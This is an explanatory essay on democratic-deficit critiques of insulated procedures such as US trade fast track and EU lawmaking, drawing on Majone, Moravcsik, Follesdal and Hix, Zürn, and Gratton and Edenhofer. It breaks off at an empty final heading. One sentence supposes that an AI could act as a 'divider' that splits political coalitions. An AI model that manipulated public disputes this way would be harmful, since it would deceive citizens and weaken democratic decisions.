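# Democratic-Deficit Critiques and Populist Backlash Against Insulated Decision Procedures

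## What insulated procedures are and what critics say is wrong with them

An insulated decision procedure limits who can see, change, delay or reverse a measure while its authors are still working on it. In the spring of 2015, the United States Senate debated one such procedure. The Obama administration was negotiating the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement among twelve countries, and wanted Congress to agree beforehand to vote on the finished deal without amending it. The public could not read the draft. Senators could, under conditions that Barbara Boxer (2015), a California Democrat, described to the chamber on 12 May in *The Middle Class*. Only staff with a security clearance could come with her, and a guard told her to hand over her electronics. She could take notes, but the guard would keep them in a file. Boxer said the majority wanted her to "give up your right, Senator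 Boxer, to amend this trade agreement".

Boxer had done this once before, when she voted in 1988 for the authority under which the government negotiated the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and five years later voted against the agreement. She said, "when I saw the deal, I knew I could not fix it".

Critics say insulated procedures create a democratic deficit, meaning that an institution holds more power than its accountability to voters justifies. They make this criticism of US trade policy, the European Union and central banks. They could soon make it of AI policy, since several 2026 proposals would create AI emergency procedures, which are rules made in advance that let officials restrict or shut down an AI system faster than ordinary lawmaking allows.

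### Four devices and the usual reasons for them

Most insulation comes from four devices: secret drafting, delegation to unelected experts, a ban on amendments, and deadlines. Procedures often combine them, as they did in 2015, but each device has its own rationale.

Secret drafting keeps a text from the public, and sometimes from most legislators, until the negotiators have finished. In American trade talks, the United States Trade Representative, a presidential appointee, leads the drafting, and the office classifies its draft agreements, according to *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2018), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The standard justification is that secrecy helps negotiators bargain. Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican who co-wrote the 2015 bill, told the Senate that "some level of confidentiality is essential to getting a good deal",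 and compared the talks to a union's contract negotiations and to the sale of a house. He was answering two Democrats, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Joe Manchin, in *Unanimous Consent Request* (2015). Warren had already argued that the other TPP governments had seen the American positions, so publication would reveal nothing new to them. Hatch's union comparison is the better of the two, because union members, like members of Congress, vote yes or no on a deal that others negotiated in private.

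Delegation moves the decision itself to people voters do not choose, such as negotiators, regulators, judges or central bankers. A body that has public authority but is outside voters' direct control is called a non-majoritarian institution. The usual argument for delegating is that specialists can resist pressures that elected politicians face. The standard example comes from American trade history. In the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930, Congress set prohibitively high tariffs for producers who wanted protection, and trading partners retaliated. Four years later, Congress let the president cut tariffs by agreement within preset limits. Some accounts reported in the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA) and the Role of Congress in Trade Policy* say it did so partly to escape special interests. Delegation may not keep those interests out, however. The administration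 takes technical trade advice from 17 sector committees, 16 for industry and one for agriculture, while labour and the environment have separate policy committees.

Under a ban on amendments, legislators can only accept or reject the whole package. The case for the ban goes back to the 1960s. In 1966 Congress told the Johnson administration not to negotiate commitments on anything but tariffs. The administration negotiated other commitments anyway, and Congress declined to implement them. This gave foreign governments reason to doubt that the United States would carry out the agreements it signed. An amended bill would raise a milder form of the same doubt, because the law would then implement something other than the agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Bills for Trade Agreements* gives a second, procedural reason: if the House and the Senate passed different versions,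 they would have to reconcile them, and Congress has never found a way to force its two chambers to agree by a given date. Critics answer that modern trade agreements affect so much domestic policy that legislators should be able to amend the bills like any others.

Deadlines stop a committee or a determined minority from killing a measure by never letting it come to a vote. The Senate Finance Committee gave this reason when Congress created the trade procedure in 1974, writing that trading partners "have expressed an unwillingness to negotiate without some assurances" of a decision within a definite time. A democratic argument for deadlines is that they protect the majority's right to decide, but they also prevent opponents from delaying a vote until the public has learned about the measure.

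Warren objected most sharply to how these devices combine. The administration had promised to publish the TPP months before Congress voted on it. But by then, she said, Congress could no longer amend the deal, stop it or slow it down, so citizens would see the text only after their representatives had lost the ability to act on their comments. Warren overstated this a little, since a majority could still vote no, but her point about timing still holds. Hatch argued that the prospect of defeat would keep the negotiators honest. Warren and Manchin wanted the draft published at least 60 days before Congress granted fast-track authority, and pointed out that George W. Bush's administration had released a draft of another large trade agreement in 2001, months before it received that authority.

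### How fast track works in the United States

Presidents already have the power to negotiate trade agreements. Under fast track, which Congress renamed trade promotion authority in 2002, Congress agrees to vote on the result quickly and without changes if the president pursues the aims it has set and keeps it informed. The U.S. Congress' *114th Congress Public Law 26*, passed in June 2015, sets out the terms of the most recent version. An agreement qualifies only if it makes progress towards a list of negotiating objectives, which range from farm exports to enforceable labour standards and cross-border data flows.

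| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 90 days before talks open | The president notifies Congress and states the objectives |
| At least 30 days before talks open | The president publishes a detailed summary of the objectives |
| During the talks | The trade representative consults the committees and gives any member who asks access to pertinent documents, classified ones included |
| At least 90 days before signing | The president notifies both chambers of the intention to sign |
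| At least 60 days before signing | The president publishes the text |
| Within 60 days after signing | The president lists the changes that the agreement requires in US law |
| At least 30 days before submitting the bill | The president sends Congress the final legal text |
| On a date the president chooses | The president submits the implementing bill |
| Normally up to 45 session days | Committees in each chamber consider the bill, without amending it; if they do nothing, it goes to the floor anyway |
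| Up to 20 hours of debate in each chamber | Members vote, with no amendments and no filibuster; a simple majority decides |

The implementing bill may only approve the agreement and make changes to US law that are "strictly necessary or appropriate" to carry it out. Congress added the word "strictly" in 2015, after years of argument over how much a president could put in a bill that nobody may amend.

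Much of Congress's influence comes before the president submits the bill, although the table, read from the bottom up, makes the process look like a rubber stamp. The House Ways and Means Committee and the Senate Finance Committee customarily hold a "mock markup" beforehand, in which they go through a draft and propose changes. The president is free to ignore these changes, but doing so is risky. Congress can strip an agreement of its fast-track treatment if the president has consulted too little or strayed from the objectives, and the resolutions that do this reach the floor only through the same two committees. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the arrangement may leave Congress with control comparable in many respects to its control of ordinary legislation. That may be true of Congress as an institution, but it is less clearly true of individual senators, because the process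 was much more closed to nearly everyone outside the leading committees. Manchin, for example, could read the TPP draft but could not bring the aide who understood trade, because the aide lacked a clearance, and could not discuss it with him afterwards.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022) records that, up to the end of 2022, Congress had approved every agreement a president submitted under the procedure. The figure is hard to interpret. Legislators may see too many drawbacks in rejecting a finished deal. Presidents may also withhold agreements that would fail and revise others before submitting them. Congress had the administration renegotiate several chapters of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), NAFTA's replacement, before it was submitted. However, Congress did not receive the new text before the bill was introduced, and the committees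 held no mock markup of it.

The 2015 fast-track authority expired on 1 July 2021, and fast track is still not in force in December 2026. In *Democrats won Congress. Now they must win back trade policy*, the former US trade official Desirée LeClercq (2026) writes that Trump used the authority once, for the USMCA, and Biden never did. LeClercq regards the lapse as a loss for Congress, which gave up its main say over negotiations while both presidents acted alone under old tariff statutes. Boxer had seen fast track as the surrender of a legislator's power. The two views are compatible because fast track gives Congress less control than an ordinary bill would, but more than it has when a president acts alone. A critic of an insulated procedure therefore has to ask what would replace it.

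### How the European Union makes laws and trade agreements

EU lawmaking has no formal equivalent of the American amendment ban. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The Council, made up of national ministers, and the directly elected Parliament can both amend it in up to three rounds, called readings. It passes only if both approve the same text. This "ordinary legislative procedure" covers 85 policy areas, by the European Parliament's count.

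In practice the bargaining mostly happens in trilogues, closed meetings in which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the text between them. Supporters value their speed. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), the Parliament's own research staff, found that the two chambers reached agreement at first reading on 89 per cent of files in the 2014–2019 term and 86 per cent in the next. Members of the Parliament can still propose changes when the text comes to the full chamber, but any amendment puts the deal at risk because the Council has not accepted the changed text. The effect resembles an up-or-down vote, though no rule imposes one. Originally the Parliament's negotiators did not have to report back to their committee, and their team left out the shadow rapporteurs, the members who follow a bill for the other political groups.

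Trade agreements follow a different procedure, under Article 218 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*. The Council authorises talks and gives the negotiators directives, and the Commission conducts the talks. The Council then decides on signature, the Parliament gives or withholds its consent to the whole agreement, and the Council concludes it. National parliaments have no say if everything in the agreement falls within the EU's exclusive powers, as most trade policy does. If the agreement also touches powers that the EU shares with its members, it is a "mixed" agreement and national parliaments must ratify it too, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

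The legal classification of a treaty decides how many legislatures can block it, and governments have some choice because they can split one deal into two. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) described this option for the agreement with Mercosur, the South American trade bloc: an interim agreement containing only EU powers could take effect first, while the full version waited for the member states to ratify it. The practical case for splitting is that one national parliament can otherwise hold up a deal for the whole Union. To an opponent, it looks like changing the procedure to remove a veto.

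### From a closed procedure to a divided public

Complaints like these suit populism, a politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite and claims to speak for the people. A guarded reading room makes that story easier to tell. But anger about trade is not always a procedural grievance, meaning anger at how a decision was made rather than at what it did. Boxer's speech contains some procedural grievance, but she spent far more time on wages and factory closures. Manchin's complaint was more clearly procedural, since he said that he might be able to support the TPP itself but objected to approving fast track without any input into the deal. Hatch suspected that many opponents used the "supposed lack of transparency as an excuse", which may have been true of some.

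Manchin's position also shows how procedure can become a wedge issue, splitting a coalition whose members would accept the same policy but disagree about how to adopt it. A divider is an actor, human or AI, that gains when its opponents are split and works to split them. It can use such a dispute without caring about trade rules or parliamentary rights.

From these pieces one can build a claim with four links. Insulation causes procedural grievance. The grievance feeds a political backlash. A divider can enlarge it. And the resulting split weakens a response that most people wanted. Each step sounds plausible, which is a reason for care, because a chain of plausible steps can be improbable as a whole. If every link had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the full chain would hold about 24 per cent of the time. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

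Politicians often assert that insulation causes grievance. Ron Wyden, the Oregon Democrat who co-sponsored the 2015 bill, told Bloomberg that excessive secrecy only made people "more cynical and skeptical about trade". Researchers can test this directly in experiments by describing the same decision to everyone, randomly varying how officials are said to have reached it, and comparing the reactions. However, people may react less strongly, or differently, to a paragraph about an imaginary decision than they would to a real decision.

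Evidence on whether grievance leads to backlash comes from election results, surveys of trust and the history of particular campaigns. It is hard to separate objections to the procedure from anger over economic losses. Boxer told the Senate about a Mitsubishi television plant in Santa Ana, California, that closed three years after NAFTA passed, eliminating 400 jobs. A worker from that plant who voted against the next trade deal may have cared about the closed negotiations, or only about the job. A statistical study has to distinguish these motives. A correlation between distrust and populist voting does not do so, since populist campaigns can also teach their supporters to distrust.

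Influence campaigns that researchers have detected while they were running are relevant to the divider. Platforms and governments can often establish what the operators posted and roughly how many people saw it. It is much harder to find out whether the posts changed anyone's mind, and a divider that repeats an existing quarrel may add little to it.

Testing the last link, from a split to a weaker response, requires cases in which most people wanted action and the main dispute was over the method. The euro crisis and the pandemic are the obvious candidates, because governments then used emergency powers on a large scale. The question is whether the dispute reduced support for the policy, delayed it or weakened its substance. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the dispute, and skipping the insulated procedure would also have had drawbacks, mainly delay.

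## The argument over whether insulation is undemocratic

Whether insulated procedures are undemocratic is a separate question from how much political effect the complaint has, because people sometimes resent democratic procedures and tolerate many undemocratic ones. Scholars of the European Union have debated the first question most fully, in an exchange that peaked in 2006, the year after French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed constitution for the Union.

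In *Why There is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* (2006), Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix sorted the usual charge into five claims. European integration strengthens ministers at the expense of the national parliaments that should control them. The European Parliament is too weak to make up for this loss. No election is really about Europe, because parties fight even European Parliament campaigns over domestic matters. The institutions are too remote and unfamiliar for voters to follow. As a result, EU policy drifts away from what most voters want, usually to the right.

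The claim about the Parliament is out of date. In 2006 most EU laws still passed under a procedure that let the Parliament do little more than delay them, but it now legislates on equal terms with the Council in most fields. Follesdal and Hix defended only part of the list. They were answering Giandomenico Majone and Andrew Moravcsik, two prominent scholars who thought the deficit barely existed, and they conceded more to the two than their article's title suggests.

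### Regulation that leaves nobody worse off

Majone describes the EU as a "regulatory state". Its budget is tiny, so it governs mainly by writing rules. As Follesdal and Hix reconstruct it, his case against majority control goes like this:

1. Regulation corrects market failures, and it can do so in a way that benefits some people and harms nobody. (Economists call such a change Pareto-improving.)
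2. An elected majority would pull the rules towards its own short-term wishes, at the minority's expense and eventually at its own.
3. The EU mostly regulates.
4. So elected majorities should not control EU policy.

Follesdal and Hix accept that voting may well spoil a policy that really has no losers. But they doubt that many EU policies fit this description, and they arrange them on a scale. Product safety standards and court rulings on property come closest to having one right answer. Interest rates and competition policy come next, since governments delegate these to win trust but some people may still lose. Most EU market rules are further along the scale. Opening a market hurts firms that sold only to customers at home, and limits on factory emissions cost producers money. The EU budget is at the far end, paying large sums to farmers and poor regions and spreading the cost over taxpayers.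 Moravcsik agrees with the critics on this point. In *What can we learn from the Collapse of European Constitutional Project?* (2006), he called it "absurd" to think that trade and regulatory policy redistributes nothing.

Majone replied in the same 2006 forum that debate helps when people are looking for efficient solutions but is "counterproductive when the issues are redistributive", and he pointed to the endless quarrels over farm subsidies. Taken alone, that argument would shield decisions that have losers from debate. But he also held that only fairly homogeneous national communities can legitimately decide how to share income, so the EU should stay out of such decisions. Follesdal and Hix answer that the EU is already heavily involved in redistribution, and that Majone's position would mean handing many of its powers back to the member states.

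The argument about credibility holds up better because it does not assume that no one loses. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, starts from the fact that one parliament cannot bind the next. Once a water company has paid for a treatment plant, politicians can please voters by holding prices below the company's long-run costs, and the company cannot move its plant and pipes elsewhere. A company that foresees this will build too little. If an independent regulator sets the price, the promise of a fair return becomes believable. Majone notes that some economic historians use this argument to explain why nearly thirty American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, when cities had been setting the rules. The same problem arises between countries. If EU governments agreed to fine polluters but each enforced the agreement alone, each would have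 a reason to be lenient with its own firms.

Follesdal and Hix concede that governments may delegate to build trust. They add that a sudden need for action can outweigh the trust lost by acting, and that politicians who answer to voters should make that trade-off.

Majone, too, wanted regulators to be accountable. He asked them to give reasons for their decisions, which courts and the public could then examine. He thought that overriding them should be neither too easy nor too hard, because a regulator that politicians can override at will is not independent, and one that they can almost never override loses legitimacy. His model was German merger control, where the economics minister could approve a merger that the Federal Cartel Office had blocked. Ministers rarely used this power, which required them to hear another independent body first and to act in full public view.

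The European Central Bank (ECB) fares badly by this standard. A simple parliamentary majority could change the law governing Germany's central bank, but changing the ECB's status requires a treaty amendment approved by every member state. Majone thought this was partly excusable because the new bank had to establish its credibility in fighting inflation, but he also thought the treaty could have made it more accountable. Moravcsik, too, considers the ECB the one EU institution whose democratic credentials are seriously in doubt.

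### Checks, delegation and rivals for office

*In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'* (Moravcsik 2002) argues that critics should compare the EU with real democracies rather than with an ideal one that exists nowhere. It also argues that the EU restrains its officials at least as tightly as national systems do, and that where EU officials are left free, they do jobs that national democracies also insulate from political pressure. If both of these further claims hold, the EU is about as legitimate as its member states.

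There is a lot of evidence for the restraints. Under the rules of 2002, an ordinary EU law needed between 74 and 100 per cent of the weighted votes in the Council, more than any national legislature required. Courts could strike it down. National administrations had to carry it out, because the EU had about one-fortieth as many staff as the comparable civilian part of the US federal government. National ministers dominate the system, and their own voters can remove them.

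The premise about delegation rests on what Moravcsik calls a selection effect. EU officials have the most freedom in central banking, constitutional law, prosecution, technical administration and trade diplomacy. Judging the EU by these is a bit like judging a country's democracy by its central bank and supreme court. He gives three reasons why democracies insulate such work: most citizens have no time to become experts, minorities need protection from majorities, and small groups with a lot at stake often capture open political contests. Because of this risk of capture, he argues, an insulated body may represent the public better than an elected one.

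His main example is trade, where a few protected industries lobby harder than millions of consumers. In *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?* (2004), he pointed out that many Europeans who deplored the democratic deficit also wanted the United States to keep fast track, which let the executive "act with minimal legislative constraints". The point is fair, but it assumes that narrow interests have less influence over negotiators than over legislators. Follesdal and Hix think the opposite is often true, because producers lobby hardest where officials regulate them. The industry committees that advise American negotiators lend this objection some support. Follesdal and Hix also dispute that having many checks protects the majority. Every extra veto gives a determined minority another chance to block what most people want, as the American gun lobby has repeatedly done.

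They accept that EU laws may be fairly close to what the median European voter wants, and they call the claim of a right-wing bias "quite possibly incorrect". They also admit that if democracy meant only matching policy to voters' current wishes, it would be difficult to explain what is wrong with the EU.

Critics of insulation think democracy means more than giving people what they want, for two reasons. First, a kind and competent king might also give people what they want, but nothing would make him continue or guarantee a kind successor. Second, voters form their opinions partly by listening to parties argue, so experts who satisfy today's opinions may be satisfying ones that an open argument would have changed.

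Their own argument starts from a minimal account of democracy that most theorists would accept. In a democracy, rival leaders compete for power under settled rules and argue over how to use it, nearly all adults can vote, the votes decide who wins, and the winners respond to the voters. EU citizens do vote, but they never choose between rival candidates to run the EU or rival programmes for it. The EU therefore fails to meet even this minimal standard, however good its laws are.

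National democracies don't elect their central bankers either, as Moravcsik can answer, but their citizens can elect a party that promises to rewrite the central bank's law, and that party can then do it. EU citizens have no comparable route. The large majorities that Moravcsik counts as safeguards against bad new laws also protect bad old ones, so his comparison with national practice is incomplete unless it covers how hard a decision is to undo.

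Follesdal and Hix thought the remedy might be as modest as having politicians compete openly for the presidency of the Commission and publish manifestos before the European elections. The European parties tried a version of this in 2014, when national leaders nominated the winning party's candidate. In 2019 the leaders nominated Ursula von der Leyen, who had not been a candidate, so the contest's effect still depends heavily on their willingness to accept the result.

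### Voters who do not care about EU policy

Moravcsik doubts that a contest would change much, because voters are not interested. He lists west Europeans' top five issues as health care, education, law and order, pensions and social security, and taxation. None was mainly handled by the EU, which dealt with trade barriers, technical standards and foreign aid. In 2006 he added that the average voter has fewer than two issues firmly enough in mind to affect their vote, and that European policy had not played a major role in western Europe's national elections for four decades. People also told pollsters that the European Parliament had real influence, yet stayed at home on election day, which suggests that giving it more powers would not raise turnout.

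Moravcsik argued that asking people to vote on EU questions therefore produces badly informed votes about something else. He cited the 2001 Irish referendum that rejected the Treaty of Nice, and he read the French and Dutch referendum results of 2005 the same way, as anger at national governments over unemployment and welfare. One way to make people care would be to give them a stake. The political scientist Philippe Schmitter had proposed replacing farm and regional subsidies with a guaranteed income for the poorest third of Europeans. Moravcsik agreed that this would get everyone's attention, but thought it might destroy the Union.

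Follesdal and Hix reply that he has partly reversed cause and effect. Voters ignore an issue when parties don't fight over it, and European parties have mostly colluded to keep Europe out of their campaigns. Their example is labour-market reform. An EU law on hiring and firing would affect millions of people, but no party had anything to gain by campaigning for or against one at the European level, so the public never heard the case for either side.

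Both accounts predict that voters will say little about European questions in quiet times, so those periods offer little help in telling the accounts apart. The euro crisis and Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU provoked wide public argument, which makes it difficult to maintain that European questions are dull by nature. These events do not settle the dispute, however, because the stakes rose along with the arguments, and Moravcsik had always said that people would pay attention once they had something to lose. Anyone designing an insulated procedure faces the practical difficulty that voters' indifference can justify it only while they remain indifferent.

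### Results, process and opposition

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf supplied the terms many people now use for this dispute. Input legitimacy is the acceptance a government earns by giving citizens a say, and output legitimacy is the acceptance it earns by producing good results. Majone's case for independent regulators relies almost entirely on output legitimacy, a weakness he recognised himself. Moravcsik quotes him in 2006 as finding Europe's poor economic growth worrying "also from a normative viewpoint", since an institution judged by its results has little other claim to legitimacy when the results are bad.

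Scharpf argued that the EU falls short on output as well. Its treaties make it easy to remove barriers to trade but hard to agree on common social protection. Countries then compete for investment, and each has a reason to cut welfare spending that most of its citizens want to keep. Moravcsik considered this the most careful version of the deficit charge, but he found little sign of a race to the bottom. Welfare spending was roughly stable, and Scharpf himself had found the danger in only a few areas. Follesdal and Hix thought the evidence was still inconclusive.

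Vivien Schmidt, an American political scientist, added throughput legitimacy, which comes from an open and fair process between the citizens' say and the result. The three terms separate complaints that usually arrive together. Barbara Boxer's objection to the guard who kept her notes on the Pacific trade deal was about throughput, her loss of the right to amend was about input, and the closed factories were about output. In Schmidt's view, good results can partly make up for citizens having little say, and a strong say can make up for poor results. An open and fair process adds little legitimacy by itself, but a secretive or corrupt one can undermine the other two kinds. If she is right, Majone's remedies, such as published reasons and review by courts, can prevent some distrust but cannot make up for the lack of an election.

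In *Political Opposition and the European Union* (2007), the Irish political scientist Peter Mair asked what people do when an election cannot change the policy they dislike. He took from the American theorist Robert Dahl the idea that democracies passed three milestones: the right to vote, the right to representation and the right to organise an opposition. Mair argued that the EU never reached the third. He expected that either opposition would die out or people would turn against the EU itself.

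A Dutch voter who dislikes a national law that opens up the market for services can support a party that promises to repeal it. If it is an EU law, no party can take office in Brussels on such a promise, so she can either give up or vote against the EU the next time she is asked about it. Follesdal and Hix write that without a visible opposition inside the system, citizens cannot distinguish opposing its current policies from opposing the system as a whole.

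In *Popular Democracy and the European Union Polity* (2005), Mair treated the EU as a symptom of a wider habit of moving contested questions out of electoral politics. On that view, Moravcsik is right that national governments insulate the same functions, but this may mean that they have the same problem.

The evidence on Mair's mechanism was thin in 2006, and some of it pointed the other way. Majone noted that only tiny percentages of those who voted against the constitution gave "not democratic enough" as a reason. This counts against the idea that the no voters were demanding more democracy. It counts less against Mair, because the imaginary Dutch voter would tell a pollster that she disliked the services law, even if she voted no because the lack of an opposition left her no better way to show it. This also makes his theory harder to test. *The EU in Crisis*, a critique of democratic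 reformers, argues that people are unhappy with the EU's policies as much as with its form of government, and that making the EU more democratic will not reduce their disagreements about policy. That is surely true, but Mair's claim was about where voters direct their anger, and those who can replace a government may stay just as angry without turning against the constitution.

### Three provisions and one vote

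Much of this argument changes when applied to an American ban on amendments instead of the EU. Follesdal and Hix's main objection hardly applies, because Americans choose between rival parties when they elect the president and Congress, and candidates can campaign against a trade deal. The ban is also easier to defend than the ECB. Members of Congress adopt fast track knowingly, for a limited time, and as a rule of their own proceedings, which either chamber has the constitutional right to change. They can also still vote no at the end. By Majone's standards, this is close to an ideal balance between commitment and control, although a challenge still has to get past the trade committees.

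The remaining objection is about what a yes-or-no vote hides. For example, a 100-seat legislature might have to accept or reject a trade agreement with three provisions. The numbers are each bloc's estimates of what it gains or loses from each provision, compared with having no agreement.

| Bloc | Seats | Lower tariffs | Labour standards | Longer drug patents | Whole package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
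| Farm | 40 | +4 | +1 | −2 | +3 |
| Union | 35 | −3 | +4 | −2 | −1 |
| Pharmaceutical | 25 | +2 | −1 | +3 | +4 |

The package passes by 65 votes to 35 because the farm and pharmaceutical blocs both gain from it. Yet the farm and union blocs, which together hold 75 seats, oppose the longer patents. If they could strike that provision, the rest would pass unanimously, because it would be worth +5 to the farm bloc and +1 to each of the others.

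A defender of the ban will object that the other country may refuse the amended deal, leaving everyone with nothing. The union bloc would gladly take that risk, since it prefers no agreement to the whole package. The farm bloc gets 3 for certain if it leaves the patents in. If it strikes them, it gets 5 if the other country accepts and 0 if it refuses, so it should strike them only if it puts the chance of acceptance above 60 per cent. An amendment ban prevents the farm bloc from making this judgement. The bloc made a vaguer one when it voted for fast track, before it knew what the agreement would contain, but consenting to a rule in advance does not amount to consenting to everything that someone later does with it.

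The ban also gives power to whoever writes the package. The negotiators could lengthen the patents until they cost the farm bloc almost 5, and it would still vote yes, because a small gain is better than none. Follesdal and Hix quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider: "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". A president who needs the farm bloc's goodwill for other things may not push it that far, and the mock markup lets the bloc complain before the text is final, but neither gives the bloc a right to change the text.

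With different numbers, the same ban protects everyone. Suppose each bloc gains 5 from one provision that only it wants and loses 2 from each of the other two. Every bloc gains 1 overall, so the package passes unanimously. But each provision would fail in a separate vote, and if the blocs struck them one after another, they would end up with nothing. All three therefore have good reason to accept the ban. Legislatures make many of their bargains by bundling, and a majority against one part does not prove that the whole is illegitimate. It matters who put the bundle together and whether the objectors had any chance to test how much of it was necessary.

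In the original example, nobody votes on the patents alone. On the public record, the farm bloc supports an agreement that lengthens patents and the union bloc opposes it, although both think longer patents are a bad idea. A union member can accuse a farm member of selling out to the drug companies, and the farm member has no recorded vote to cite in reply. The 75-seat coalition has split 40 to 35 over a package that neither side wrote, and anyone who wanted to divide it could exploit that existing disagreement.

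## Theories of how insulation produces backlash

Scholars disagree about why insulated procedures might provoke a backlash. Some think people object to the procedure itself, because they resent being unable to change a decision. Others think people just want a different decision, and attack the procedure because it prevents them from getting one.

### Zürn's silent majority

In an essay for the American Social Science Research Council, the German political scientist Michael Zürn gives the longest causal account. It starts with a bargain in Western democracies after the Second World War, in which unions accepted open markets and exporters accepted a welfare state that would cushion workers against the resulting shocks. As the conflict between capital and labour eased, the large parties moved towards the centre and sought votes in every class, becoming what political scientists call catch-all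 parties. Their leaders tightened control over members who still wanted the old programmes, and voters came to see the parties as organisations for winning office. Trust in parties and parliaments fell.

Politicians then handed more decisions to non-majoritarian institutions, partly because people trusted those institutions more. In 2008, people in all 22 countries covered by the European Social Survey had more confidence in the legal system than in parliament or the parties. Politicians could also blame a court or a central bank for compromises that their own supporters disliked. Majone argued that politicians delegate to gain credibility, which became more valuable from the 1980s because of competition for foreign investment.

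According to Zürn, these institutions have a "cosmopolitan bias", meaning that they favour open borders, individual rights and authority above the nation state. The bias comes partly from the jobs they do, since courts defend minorities against majorities and international organisations hold governments to trade agreements. It also comes from their way of arguing, which relies on expertise and excludes people with less education and fewer contacts abroad. Few voters noticed until the euro crisis, when leaders made the main decisions in Brussels rather than in national parliaments.

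A voter who dislikes open borders now finds that the main parties all support them and that a new government could do little to change them. Peter Mair described the same lack of an effective opposition in the EU, and Zürn extends the point to national democracies. An authoritarian populist party can tell this voter that he belongs to a silent majority whose will the elites have suppressed. In Zürn's view, backlash requires both unwelcome policies and a belief that no election can change them.

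Zürn thinks the two standard explanations of populism leave gaps that his account fills. The first is economic insecurity. It does not explain why people who lose from globalisation vote for populists when left-wing parties promise them more protection, or why populist parties do about as well in Scandinavia as in the far less equal English-speaking countries. The second is a cultural backlash against feminism, multiculturalism and similar changes. It does not explain why authoritarian populists all attack the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization, which are not known for promoting feminist ideas.

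Combining the two explanations makes these puzzles look less serious. A worker who lost her job to imports has an economic reason to dislike the World Trade Organization. If she also dislikes immigration, she has a cultural reason to choose a populist party over a left-wing one. Zürn's account better explains what populists say about politics itself. The Alternative for Germany attacks the "system parties", though much of its economic programme resembles theirs. But attacking the system is also an easy way for any new party to stand out.

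The word "majority" is also a problem, because populist parties won an average of about 22 per cent of the vote in 33 European countries in 2018. Zürn himself says that the public is divided on many issues. Supporters of these parties may believe that only judges and central bankers block the policies they want, when a parliament with full powers would reject those policies too. Zürn's theory requires only that they believe this, but if they are mistaken, returning power to parliaments to satisfy them might disappoint them.

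He proposes bringing majority procedures back into these institutions. He wants central banks to return to the tasks they had in the 1980s, and international bodies, above all the EU, to hold open public debates about policy choices.

### Expert rule as insurance

Gabriele Gratton, an economist at the University of New South Wales, and Jacob Edenhofer, a doctoral student in politics at Oxford, ask why a majority that can do as it likes would give power away. In their model, which they describe in ProMarket, they assume that experts choose whatever policy brings the greatest total benefit. They admit this may be too kind to experts, but it lets them show that experts and majorities would clash even if experts had no biases of their own.

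Gratton and Edenhofer imagine 100 voters and two policies. Policy A gives 60 of the voters 11 each and the other 40 nothing, while policy B gives everyone 10. A majority vote chooses A, which yields a total of 660, while experts choose B, which yields 1,000. Minorities therefore do better under experts, and a majority that expects to become a minority may want to put experts in charge first. Gratton and Edenhofer call this "intertemporal political insurance".

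Some invented numbers illustrate the choice. Suppose experts give a group 0.6 in every period, while majority rule gives it 1 when it wins and 0 when it loses. If its chance of winning is *p*, majority rule is worth *p* on average, so the group prefers experts as long as *p* is below 0.6. Even a group that expects to win 55 per cent of the time would rather leave the policy to experts. (A group that dislikes risk would do so at still better odds.)

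Now suppose there is a rival group, and whichever group is in power decides how the country will make policy after the next election, looking no further ahead. If experts give both groups 0.6, either group, when in power, prefers experts if its chance of re-election is below 60 per cent and majority rule if it is higher.

But suppose the experts' policies give the first group 0.8 and the second 0.4. The total is still 1.2, more than the 1 that majority rule produces. The first group, when in power, delegates unless its chance of re-election is above 80 per cent. The second takes power back whenever its chance is above 40 per cent. If governments have between a 40 and an 80 per cent chance of re-election, every change of government reverses the arrangement.

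The full model has the same three outcomes: lasting rule by experts, lasting majority rule, and cycles between the two. Cycles occur when majorities are moderately secure, the same issue stays important, and the experts' policies keep favouring the same side. If the important issue changes often, majorities gain little from insuring themselves on today's issue and seldom do so.

Experts can therefore lose power while doing their job well. UNSW BusinessThink's *The democracy seesaw* quotes Gratton and Edenhofer describing expert-run democracies as "victims of their own success". They cite Germany's "debt brake", a constitutional rule of 2009 that limits federal borrowing to 0.35 per cent of GDP. Both the Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats supported it. In late 2023 the Constitutional Court's strict interpretation of the rule upended the budget of a government led by the Social Democrats,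 who then pressed for reform. Gratton and Edenhofer think the ruling showed that the rule would consistently favour those who wanted tight budgets. The Social Democrats' push for reform fits the model, but a government that had just lost its budget would have wanted a looser rule anyway.

The insurance idea is older than their model. The political scientist Terry Moe argued that groups in power protect the agencies they create because their opponents may one day control those agencies. They write detailed mandates, limit political oversight and give courts a larger role. These rigid rules also hamper the agency while its creators are still in charge. The protection works best in a system like the American one, where many veto points make laws hard to repeal. Fast track gave weaker protection because opponents only had to let it expire.

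Moe treated uncertainty about elections as a constant. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo 2001) presents a formal model in which it varies. In the model, when one group usually wins, only the weaker group insulates its programmes, because it rarely holds office and needs them to last. When elections are close, the rivals may leave each other's programmes alone instead of insulating their own, provided both gain enough from doing so. This complicates the theory that insecure majorities turn to experts, because an insecure majority that trusts its opponents to reciprocate does not need insulation.

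Gratton and Edenhofer doubt that stronger checks and balances would stop the cycles. Voters who trust the constitution to restrain a leader have less reason to fear one with authoritarian ambitions, so they may elect such leaders more often. Stronger checks could therefore reduce the danger in any one term but increase it in the long run.

The model produces backlash without procedural grievance. The group that gets 0.4 from the experts wants to change the procedure because it would gain from the change. It may call the experts undemocratic, and even believe it, but in the model it would drop the complaint if the experts gave it 0.8.

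### Mistrust and purges

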